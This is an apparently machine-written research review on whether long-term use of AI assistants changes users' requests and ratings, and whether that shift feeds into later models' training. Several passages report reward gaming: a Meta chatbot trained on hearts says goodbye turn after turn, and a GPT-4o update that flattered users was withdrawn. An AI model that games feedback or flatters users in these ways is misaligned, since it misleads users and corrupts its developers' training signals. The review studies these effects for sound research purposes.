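# How sustained use of AI assistants changes users and their feedback: judging the longitudinal evidence

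## Deciding what would count as a change in users or their feedback

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Many people use one for months, and over that time they may change what they ask, which replies they prefer, how they write and how they rate replies. The companies that make the assistants collect conversations and ratings and train later models on some of them. A change in users could therefore affect the next model, which would then affect users. It is hard to test whether this happens, because quite different events can produce the same rise in ratings.

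### How conversations and ratings reach a model

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The result can continue a document but does not reliably behave like an assistant, so developers add a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune the model on good example replies written by people or existing models, and then run reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Those scores are the reward signals. Developers usually use several at once (correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply), and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

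User ratings can supply one of these signals, but very few replies get a rating, and training needs a score for every reply. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating a reply would get. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a full example from Meta, whose chatbot let users press on a reply and attach a heart. About one reply in a thousand got one. The team took a million examples from live traffic, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart. They then trained new versions of the chatbot on that estimate alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test that assigned users to versions at random, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also said goodbye unusually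 often, as discussed below.

Ratings can also influence a model indirectly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters, using fresh user traffic to develop those that followed the public launch. They trained predictors of several user behaviours, including thumbs, hearts and whether the person kept talking within ten minutes. They judged these predictors too easy to game as direct rewards, and used two of them only to help rank candidate replies for the set of training examples. Paid annotators supplied the main preference signal. Companies also run A/B tests, giving a candidate model to a small share of users and comparing the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs and usage patterns in these tests, so ratings can help decide which model it releases even if none are used in training.

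Users' feedback can change a model quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a retrained model as often as every five hours.

Company policy determines whose data can be used for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on personal conversations unless the user opts out, and it excludes business customers by default. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation can be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trains on the chats of consumers who allow it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company separates thumbs feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with the person's other conversations.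 This protects privacy, but it also makes it very hard for anyone to follow one rater from month to month, as a study of changing raters would want to do.

### Shift that the system itself causes

Machine-learning researchers had a name for the general worry before ChatGPT existed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) defined auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs (which inputs turn up, and how often) that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. They contrasted this with crash-prediction software that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, where the weather causes the shift in inputs.

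Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks. The score rises when predictions improve, but also when the audience becomes more predictable, and the recommender's choices can make it more predictable in two ways. What it shows can change a person's preferences, so that the same reader now clicks on different things. It can also drive people away. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories, for example, may lose its moderate readers and keep the extreme ones, which would raise its measured accuracy. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever human feedback is used in training, since a system can improve its score by making people easier to satisfy.

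They do not treat this kind of shift as bad in itself. A collision alarm that works will change its own data, because drivers crash less. Their evidence comes from a toy simulation into which they wrote both effects by hand, so it doesn't show how much real users change. They tested whether the training method mattered, and it did. When an outer procedure kept copying the most accurate of 20 recommenders, simulated interests moved faster and further. The simulated audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

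Later theoretical work has the same limit. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing what users want. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) both treat models and human preferences as shaping each other over repeated rounds of training. Such work can show what would follow if users respond to models, but estimating how much they respond requires data from users.

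### Four things that can move

For assistants it helps to split Krueger's two kinds of shift into four. Take one period $t$, say a month, and hold the assistant's replies fixed. The share of all exchanges that consist of request $x$ and end in rating $f$ (thumbs up or thumbs down) is

$$R_t(x,f)=\sum_{u} w_t(u)\;p_t(x\mid u)\;c_t(u,x,f)\;g_t(f\mid u,x)$$

In words: add up, over all users, usage share × request distribution × chance of rating × rating given.

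**Usage share**, $w_t(u)$, is the fraction of all use that comes from person $u$. It changes when people join, leave, or use the assistant more or less. It can also differ between products at a single moment, so two assistants can have different raters even if no individual has changed. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which political identity predicted which assistant people picked, even when accurate answers earned them money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

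**Request distribution**, $p_t(x\mid u)$, is how person $u$ divides their use among possible requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a set of a million queries from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for their data between April 2023 and May 2024. Prompts differed measurably between earlier and later periods, between early and late adopters, and between light and heavy users. But the study could identify people only by internet address, and it compared groups. A shift over time in such data may come from the same people asking new things or from new people arriving, and in either case the cause remains unknown.

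An experiment with image generators provides causal evidence. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,893 people an older or a newer model and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten tries. People with the newer model got closer. Running the older model's users' prompts through the newer model recovered only 51% of the gain, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts. So a system's behaviour changes what people type, at least within a 25-minute session with a cash bonus. The experiment did not test whether months of using an assistant have a comparable effect.

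**Chance of rating**, $c_t(u,x,f)$, is the probability that a person who holds verdict $f$ clicks a rating. It is small. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding assistant produced about 36,000 turns over nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. It is also higher for dissatisfied users. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy, and users click 1% of the time when satisfied and 4% when dissatisfied. Thumbs-up then make up half of all ratings. If dissatisfied users tire of complaining and click only 2% of the time, the thumbs-up share rises to 67%, even though neither the replies nor the users' tastes have changed.

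Thumbs counts alone are not enough to show that this happened. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show that many combinations of true satisfaction and click rates fit the same counts equally well. In simulations where they knew the right answer, statistical corrections without outside information missed it by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber them cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. Interpreting a trend in thumbs data as a trend in opinion therefore requires some other evidence, such as a survey of a random sample of users.

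**Rating given**, $g_t(f\mid u,x)$, is the user's judgment of a reply. It has changed if the same person would now judge the same reply to the same request differently, which is what most people mean by changing preferences. This is hard to observe because the replies change too. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different months often apply to different models.

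A large shift in preference data can easily be mistaken for a change in the raters. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on preference data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on the September batch, but only 56–58% of the time on the batches from the next three months. Where annotators had chatted with the characters live, its accuracy on later batches was 50–51%, about chance. The raters themselves may not have changed, since they were paid annotators whose guidelines stayed nearly constant while the models and the conversations changed.

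### Drift and static bias

If raters choose an agreeable reply over a franker one 60 times in 100 in both January and July, they have a static bias. Drift would be a change in that rate, such as from 50 times in 100 in January to 60 in 100 after six months of using the assistant.

The two groups look identical in July. Only the January measurement distinguishes them, and it doesn't establish whether the same people answered both times or whether the assistant contributed to any change. Separating turnover from personal change requires a separate calculation. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who knows about a constant 60–40 tilt can estimate it once and discount it. If the tilt drifts, last year's correction is already wrong, and if the assistant caused the drift, the developer has to keep updating the correction as the product changes.

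Static bias in feedback can do plenty of damage even if users never change. For example, users of Meta's chatbot tended to leave a heart as they ended a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. After training with the heaviest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found cases where it said goodbye turn after turn. In its early account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users, OpenAI also cited a bias in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

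A steady trend in a model also doesn't imply a trend in its raters. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on simulated ratings, one from a mostly Democratic audience and one from a mostly Republican one. They kept the questions and the make-up of each audience fixed and raised only the number of simulated raters per question, from 10 to 50. The share of new questions on which the copies disagreed rose from 20.6% to 32.9%. More of the same feedback can keep pushing a model in the same direction. That logic is sound, but they ran each condition only once, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

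### The causal chain and what can test it

The full claim has three steps: the assistant's behaviour changes its users, the changed users produce different requests or ratings, and the different data change the next model. Any step can fail even if the others hold. For example, people might come to love flattery but never rate a response, or their ratings might shift but the developer might give them almost no weight.

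| Kind of study | Assistant changes users | Changed users produce different data | Different data change the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Show change over time; weak on cause, unless some users get a new model and others do not | The most direct evidence, provided the logs follow the same people | Show what data were available, not what training did with them |
| Surveys | Reach feelings and tastes that logs miss; need repeat interviews, and are weak on cause | Only if researchers can match answers to each person's chats and ratings | No |
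| Randomized trials | The strongest test, if they last long enough and few people drop out | Strong, if the trial also collects participants' own requests and ratings | Can compare finished models on real users |
| Text collections (essays, papers, transcripts of speech) | Show assistant-like wording spreading; rarely show who used an assistant | Only for writing and speech outside the chat | Only if later models train on that text |

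A trial that randomly gives some people an assistant and others none tests the effect of having one. To learn whether flattery from an assistant makes people like flattery more, for example, researchers instead have to randomly assign people a flattering or a plainer version, then have both groups judge the same replies at the end.

The last column contains little evidence because testing that link properly requires training models. In their main experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of a model on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and another copy on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. Across three model families, the two copies chose different answers on 12% to 41% of unseen questions on which the parties diverge widely, and in every run the average difference was in the expected direction. This is decent evidence that changing who gives feedback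 can change a model. But the 90–10 split was a deliberate stress test, and the raters were simulated from survey data.

Real changes would probably be much smaller by the time they reached training. If the people who supply a fifth of the ratings shift theirs by 10 points and everyone else's stay the same, the average shifts by 2 points. The developer then combines that average with several other reward signals.

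## Following heavy users through automatically classified conversations

In practice, only the company that runs an assistant can follow the same people's conversations for months. Those conversations are private, and there are too many for staff to read. Companies therefore use automated classification, in which a language model labels each conversation and researchers see categories and totals instead of text. This makes long studies possible, but a trend in the labels can come from the labelling model or the assistant as well as from the users.

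### OpenAI's emotion classifiers

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers for emotional content. Each one is a written question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey", which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language filter removes conversations that are not in English.
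2. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the assistant.
3. Twenty narrower classifiers look for specific behaviour. Twelve cover the user's messages (seeking support, for example), six cover the assistant's, and two cover an exchange between them. A narrow classifier runs only if a broad one linked to it gave a yes. Otherwise the software records a no.
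4. For each user, the software computes the share of conversations that got a yes from each classifier.

Running a narrow classifier only on the conversations that a broad one flags saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content. But the narrow classifier cannot recover what the broad one misses. If the broad classifier catches 90% of the relevant conversations and the narrow one catches 90% of those, together they find only 81%.

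Results from the six classifiers for the assistant's messages are especially easy to misread in a study of drift. If OpenAI released a voice model that used more pet names, the pet-name rate would rise for everyone even if no user had changed.

Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the version that checks messages one at a time, one positive result flags the whole conversation. If each message has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 10 messages has a 10% chance of one, and a conversation with 50 messages has a 39% chance. A person whose chats grow longer over the months would therefore seem to grow more emotional. When Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this on data from their randomized trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to other people's, but the overall pattern held. For the study of ordinary ChatGPT use, they had the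 model judge each conversation as a whole. This keeps per-message errors from adding up, but a longer transcript still gives the model more to misread.

There is little evidence that the classifiers work. The team checked each one against a small internal set of examples and published no error rates. They also compared the classifiers' labels with survey answers from about 400 users, and people who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. That is a reason to trust the labels for comparing groups at one time. Using them to measure a trend also requires evidence that the error rates stay constant from month to month.

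Emotional conversations are hard to label, even for people, because they are rarely only emotional. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared a similar classifier with human labels on 194 conversations from India, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. The classifier found most of the conversations that people labelled as expressing feelings, but it also put some ordinary requests in that category because the user mentioned something personal. A conversation in which someone describes a humiliating meeting and then asks for help with an email could reasonably go in either category.

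### Clio, and what aggregation hides

OpenAI's method requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that derives its categories from the conversations. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm uses these lists to group the summaries. A model then names and describes each group from a sample of its summaries, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that private information can still leak despite these protections.

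Tamkin and colleagues tested accuracy more thoroughly than the OpenAI team did. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out topics from long conversations that covered several. In a test of the whole system, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects. These are good results for broad topics, but each topic made up an average of 5% of the test set, so the test doesn't show how well Clio would track something that happens in one conversation in a thousand.

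Clio's totals also don't show how a behaviour is distributed across users. If 10% of conversations are about loneliness, every user might discuss it in a tenth of their conversations, or a tenth of the users might discuss nothing else. A rise to 15% would be just as ambiguous. The minimum group size can also make an existing habit look new. If the minimum is 50 conversations and a habit grows from 40 to 60, it appears as a new category even though it grew by only half. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

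Even the sampling method can affect the results a lot. For some analyses the team sampled conversations directly, and for others they sampled the assistant's replies and then retrieved the conversations, which gives long conversations more weight. If 90 short conversations have four replies each and 10 long, companionable ones have 40 each, the companionable ones make up 10% of conversations but 53% of replies. If a company switched from the first method to the second between two reports, companionship would appear to have risen sharply even if usage hadn't changed.

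### How classifier errors can imitate a trend

Classifier errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let $\theta$ be the true share of conversations with some feature, $r$ the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of all other conversations it flags by mistake). The flagged share is then

$$m = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this formula with a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. For an example closer to assistants, suppose that 0.1% of conversations show real emotional dependence and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives the results for 100,000 conversations and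 for two later months in which something changes.

| | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1.09% |
| New model's style raises false positives to 1.5% | 100 | 90 | 1,499 | 1.59% |
| Real cases double, classifier errors stay the same | 200 | 180 | 998 | 1.18% |

In the second row, the company has released a model with a warmer style, and the classifier more often mistakes ordinary warmth for dependence. The flagged share rises by 46%, though users have not changed. In the third row, dependence has doubled, but the flagged share rises by only 8%. Someone watching only the flagged share would therefore worry more about the month in which dependence had not increased.

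The standard correction is to solve the formula for the true share: $\theta = (m-f)/(r-f)$. This works if the error rates are up to date, but can otherwise do more harm than good. If the company applied the old 1% false-positive rate to the second row, it would get a true share of 0.66%, more than six times the real figure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when one language model grades the answers of two others. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.09 when grading the first model's biology answers and 0.38 when grading the second's. A correction that assumed the grader's error rates were the same for both models could produce an apparently confident result in favor of the worse model.

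The remedy is to remeasure the classifier's errors whenever the assistant changes. When Pinterest's figures jump, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sample and send the most influential cases to human experts before they accept the rise as real. Such checks are demanding for private conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, people would have to read about 7,700 conversations from each period, and automated classification was meant to avoid that reading.

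Published figures for assistants are often in this difficult range. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The message figure is 3 in 10,000, so one false alarm in every 10,000 messages would account for a third of it. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, and warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its methods will change.

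### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues built their classifiers for the largest published attempt to follow individual users with such tools. The study began in late 2024, after OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time. The team ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the figure as "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count classifications. The software kept the labels and linked them to internal user IDs but did not keep the text.

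Here a heavy user means someone who was among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study. Everyone who entered this group stayed in it until the end, so it grew as new people reached the top 1,000. A random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users served as a comparison group.

In mid-November 2024 a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions. The team received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset at the idea of its voice or personality changing. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether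 anyone's feelings had changed.

The conversation labels showed a clearer difference. Every classifier flagged a higher share of heavy users' conversations than of the comparison group's, and for some, including pet names, the rate was more than twice as high. The team then narrowed the heavy users to the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For the majority of these users, most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations or none. The top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few users had more than half of theirs flagged. This concentration in a few users is the study's best-supported result, so an average over all users could easily miss a large change in the few who use the assistant emotionally.

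Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months and analyzed only those who had used the assistant on at least 14 separate days, roughly half of them. For each person and each classifier, they computed the daily share of conversations that the classifier marked "yes" and fitted a straight line through those shares, so a positive slope means the share tended to rise. Most slopes were flat or negative, and a small number were positive. They concluded that users did not shift much overall, but that a small subset changed meaningfully, in both directions.

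The evidence for that subset is weak, because some slopes would rise even if nobody changed. If a person has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of a yes, every daily share is either 0% or 100%, and the fitted line will typically rise or fall by about 26 percentage points over the two weeks by luck alone. With ten conversations a day this drops to about 8 points, but among thousands of people many slopes would still look meaningful. Shuffling each person's days many times would show whether the real data contain more steep slopes than the shuffled data. The team plotted the slopes without such a test and did not fit slopes for the comparison group.

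A flat or falling slope is ambiguous too, because it tracks the share of conversations that are emotional. If someone has two emotional conversations a day while their daily total rises from 10 to 20, the share halves but the amount of emotional use stays the same. The labels also cover only Advanced Voice Mode, so a person who switched from confiding by voice to confiding by text would look as if they had stopped confiding.

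### Selecting people on their busiest day

The way people were selected for the group creates another problem, regression to the mean. If researchers select people because of one extreme measurement, the next will usually be closer to average, because the first was partly luck. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide in an epidemiology journal, warns that this can make natural variation look like real change, and that the effect is more noticeable when researchers follow only people selected on a baseline value. *Implementation Science Workshop* gives an example from healthcare: the patients who use the most care in one year are likely to use less in the next, even if nobody intervenes.

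Suppose that Advanced Voice Mode users send 20 messages a day on average, and that the correlation between one day's count and a later day's is 0.6. Someone enters the group on a day with 220 messages, which is 200 above average. The best guess for a later day is 20 + 0.6 × 200 = 140 messages, a fall of 36%, even though the person's habits have not changed. OpenAI's rule made it more likely that people would enter the group on an unusually heavy day, because everyone got a new chance to reach the top 1,000 each day.

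But OpenAI selected people on how many messages they sent, and the slopes measure how emotional their conversations were. Regression affects the second only as far as the two go together. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates the rule with parents' and children's heights. If the correlation is 0.5, parents who are one standard deviation taller than average will have children who are, on average, half a standard deviation taller than average. (The standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average.)

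For the voice users, the relevant correlation is within each person, between their daily message count and the share of that day's conversations that contain emotional cues. Suppose someone normally has emotional cues in 10% of their conversations, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 10 points, and enters the group on a day when their message count is two standard deviations above their own normal. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected emotional share on that day is 10 + 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 16%, and it then returns to 10%. If the correlation is zero, the share isn't expected to fall after entry. If people are busiest when they practise a language for hours, the correlation could be negative, and the emotional share would tend to rise after entry.

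Regression to the mean probably has a modest effect on the slope. If only the entry day is high, at 16%, and the other 13 days are at 10%, the fitted line falls by about 2 points over the two weeks. If the busy spell lasts a week, the line falls by about 8 points. Regression to the mean could therefore explain some of the falling slopes, and it could hide a slow rise, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern unless busy spells were long and emotional. The size of the effect can only be guessed because the published results do not include the correlation.

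Data from before users entered the group would help. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* predicts that when medical studies enrol patients at their worst, symptoms will rise before enrolment and fall by about the same amount afterwards. The design of the *Hotspotters Project*, a trial for people who use a lot of health care, included two to eight months of observation before treatment to capture this natural fall. OpenAI's labels begin when people enter the group. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results, since people entered only once they were already using the assistant heavily. If an assistant changes people mainly in their first weeks with it, much of the change could have happened before the study began to follow them.

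### Missing people and unknown causes

The 14-day minimum removed about half of the heavy users. Some had entered too late to reach 14 days, and others may have lost interest. The remaining slopes would be too high on average if the people who left were those whose emotional use was fading, and too low if they were the most attached users, who might have left because they disliked an update. People who stayed but used the assistant less are also hard to detect, because a day without conversations has no share to plot. Someone who went from talking every day to talking once a week, with the same mix of topics, would have a flat slope.

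The restriction to English made the group considerably smaller and limits the conclusions to people who speak mostly English to ChatGPT. People who use other languages may differ, since Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that conversations with Claude in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care.

Even a perfectly measured rise would leave its cause unknown. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the assistant's behaviour or something else, such as an event in the person's life, caused the increases they saw. A divorce could make someone lonelier, lead them to talk to ChatGPT more and make those talks more emotional, all without ChatGPT having changed them. ChatGPT might also deepen a need that the divorce created, and the labels would look the same. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare similar people who used different assistants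 over the same period, so the team also ran a randomized trial with 981 participants.

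## Separating changed users from a changed user base

Most published trends for assistants, unlike OpenAI's study of voice users, are averages over everyone who used a product in a given month. A year later, many of those people have left and others have joined, so the average can change a lot even if hardly any individual user does.

### Splitting up a change in an average

To separate changes in people from turnover, an analyst links conversations to people, preferably through their accounts, and gives each person a start date, such as the day of their first conversation. The analyst then compares each person's early and later use, and calculates how much of the overall change remains to be explained by people joining or leaving.

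A hypothetical assistant starts with 1,000 users, and 30% of their conversations are personal. A year later it has 1,500 users, and 44% of their conversations are personal. All users hold the same number of conversations.

| | Users | Personal use at the start | Personal use a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 600 | 34% | 35% |
| Leavers | 400 | 24% | – |
| Newcomers | 900 | – | 50% |
| Whole user base | 1,000, then 1,500 | 30% | 44% |

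Taking out the leavers raises the starting average from 30% to 34%, so departures account for 4 of the 14 points. The stayers go from 34% to 35%, which is 1 point of within-user change. Adding the newcomers raises the later average from 35% to 44%, so arrivals account for the other 9. If $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are the two averages for the whole user base, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the averages for the stayers, then

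$$\bar y_2-\bar y_1=\underbrace{(s_1-\bar y_1)}_{\text{departures}}+\underbrace{(s_2-s_1)}_{\text{within users}}+\underbrace{(\bar y_2-s_2)}_{\text{arrivals}}$$

A company that published only the two averages could truthfully report that personal use had risen by nearly half. Many readers would conclude that people had started confiding in the assistant, but those who used it throughout barely changed.

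Real users don't all hold the same number of conversations, and this can change the result. Suppose half of the stayers have 20% personal use and the other half 48%, which again averages 34%. If the second half doubles its number of conversations, 39% of the stayers' conversations are now personal, though nobody's own mix has changed. Counting each person once shows no change, while counting each conversation once shows a rise of 5 points. Counting people is better for finding out whether their habits changed, but counting conversations is closer to what a company collects for training.

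The 9 points for arrivals also have more than one possible explanation. The newcomers may be different kinds of people, or everyone may start at 50% while the assistant is new to them and drop later. Comparing the newcomers' first month with the stayers' first month would help, but the stayers started with an older model. Calendar date equals start date plus tenure, so no comparison can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Separating their effects always requires an outside assumption, such as that the newer model made no difference to the topic in question.

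### Bing Copilot users in 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft, published the most thorough public analysis of this kind. They had all conversations from the English-language interface of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and could identify users through account logins and cookies. The data did not show which conversation was a user's first, so they dropped everyone who appeared before 1 April and treated the remaining users as new.

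Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from these new users. The population sample has about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April and September, or 175,061 in total. The user sample has every conversation from 11,905 people. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. To include more of them, Hicke and Tomlinson took about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more active days. They called people active on 26 or more days high-activity users. These make up roughly half of the sample but a far smaller share of Copilot users, so the results for each activity level are more informative than an average over the whole sample.

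They then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and computed averages for each part. A paired test subtracted each person's first-quarter average from their last-quarter average and checked whether the mean of these differences was further from zero than chance would explain. Because the test compares each person with themselves, stable differences between people cancel out. However, the length of a quarter varies between people. It is one active day for someone active on four days and 12 for someone active on 48.

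Across the user population, messages per conversation and sentence length, which the study uses as a measure of linguistic complexity, both grew about 1.5-fold between April and September. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. These figures could easily be mistaken for evidence that people learned to use the assistant for harder things.

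Individuals changed much less than the population did. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Some trends went in opposite directions. Middle-activity users (11 to 25 days) sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population average rose. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the population changes were about three times as large as the within-user changes, and that the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large. High-activity users wrote more complex messages and did more programming and professional writing, and they already differed from other users early on. It would therefore be badly wrong to attribute the difference between heavy and light users at a single point in time to learning.

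The largest within-user change was in variety. People at every activity level pursued roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in their last quarter than in their first. Hicke and Tomlinson plausibly interpret this as a move from exploring to sticking with what works, but the number of different tasks also falls if people just have fewer conversations.

To check that new arrivals drove the population trend, they took users active on one to four days and grouped them by when they had started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the population trend. This supports their explanation, though the design probably exaggerates the effect. A person who first used Copilot on 27 September could be active on at most four days before the data ended, so the last group of "light" users includes some future heavy users, who tend to write more complex messages from the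 start. People in the earlier groups had at least six weeks to exceed four active days and be excluded, so differences among those groups are better evidence.

The population sample excludes everyone who used Copilot before April, so it starts with no regulars and accumulates them. Suppose 1,000 new people arrive every day, of whom 900 never return and 100 come back daily. Regulars are 10% of users on the first day and 77% on the thirtieth, even though the mix of newcomers is the same every day. This accumulation may explain some of the reported population trend. It would still be a change in the mix of users, so the finding that individuals changed little still holds, but Copilot's full user base may have shifted less than the sample did.

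The task-completion result deserves the least confidence. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each conversation had achieved what the user wanted. To check its judgments, Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 conversations from the public WildChat dataset, drawn equally from the model's three possible verdicts. They agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations, with a kappa of only 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement would be 72% and 81% on an ordinary mix of WildChat conversations, where most tasks are completed. Many of the disagreements were over conversations with no definite task, such as a user typing "Hi". They therefore treat completion as a measure of how concrete a request was, and the 0–2% rise in that measure is negligible.

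Averages can also hide individual change, as the Copilot study acknowledges. If half of the users raise their personal use by 11 points and the other half cut theirs by 9, the average rises by just 1, and a paired test on the mean would find almost nothing even though everyone had changed. To look for such changes, researchers could split each person's early and late conversations into random halves and compute the change separately for each half. A real change would tend to appear both times, unlike one due to chance. The Copilot study gives good evidence against a large change shared by most users over a period of up to six months, but little evidence about a minority who change a lot. The OpenAI study of voice users suggests that emotional use is concentrated in such a minority.

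*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern outside chat logs, in how people practise for rated competitions. Newer cohorts differed from older ones in ways associated with AI. But among 1,712 people active both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the 1,508 established competitors did not change their practice style when it came out. This comparison includes everyone who was active, whether or not they took up ChatGPT, so a strong effect on a few adopters might not show up in the average.

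### WildChat, and why an address is not a person

Microsoft cannot publish the Copilot conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on a larger release of WildChat, with 2.5 million conversations after filtering. The two datasets often gave different results. Information gathering rose among Copilot users and fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks, while low- and middle-activity WildChat users widened theirs. But within-user changes were again usually smaller than population changes.

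WildChat's users are unusual. Even among low-activity users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat, compared with 5.1% on Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%. WildChat users' mix of tasks and subjects was most like that of Copilot's heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that this is because people reached the free chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers. Much of the later traffic was software sending the same template over and over. Templates account for 39% of the full dataset, so the main analysis stops before September 2024, when that traffic surged.

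Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes public chat datasets as skewing toward casual use. This could be true of WildChat compared with Claude, even if WildChat's users are more work-focused than Copilot's. Either way, a trend in WildChat is weak evidence about the users of any large commercial assistant.

A more basic problem for studies of individuals is that WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, a fixed code that stands in for the internet address of their connection. One person may have several addresses, for home, work and phone, and everyone in an office or student residence may share one. Providers also reassign addresses. After filtering, WildChat has 1.8 million hashed addresses with an average of 1.4 conversations each, so most of them can't be used to study change over time.

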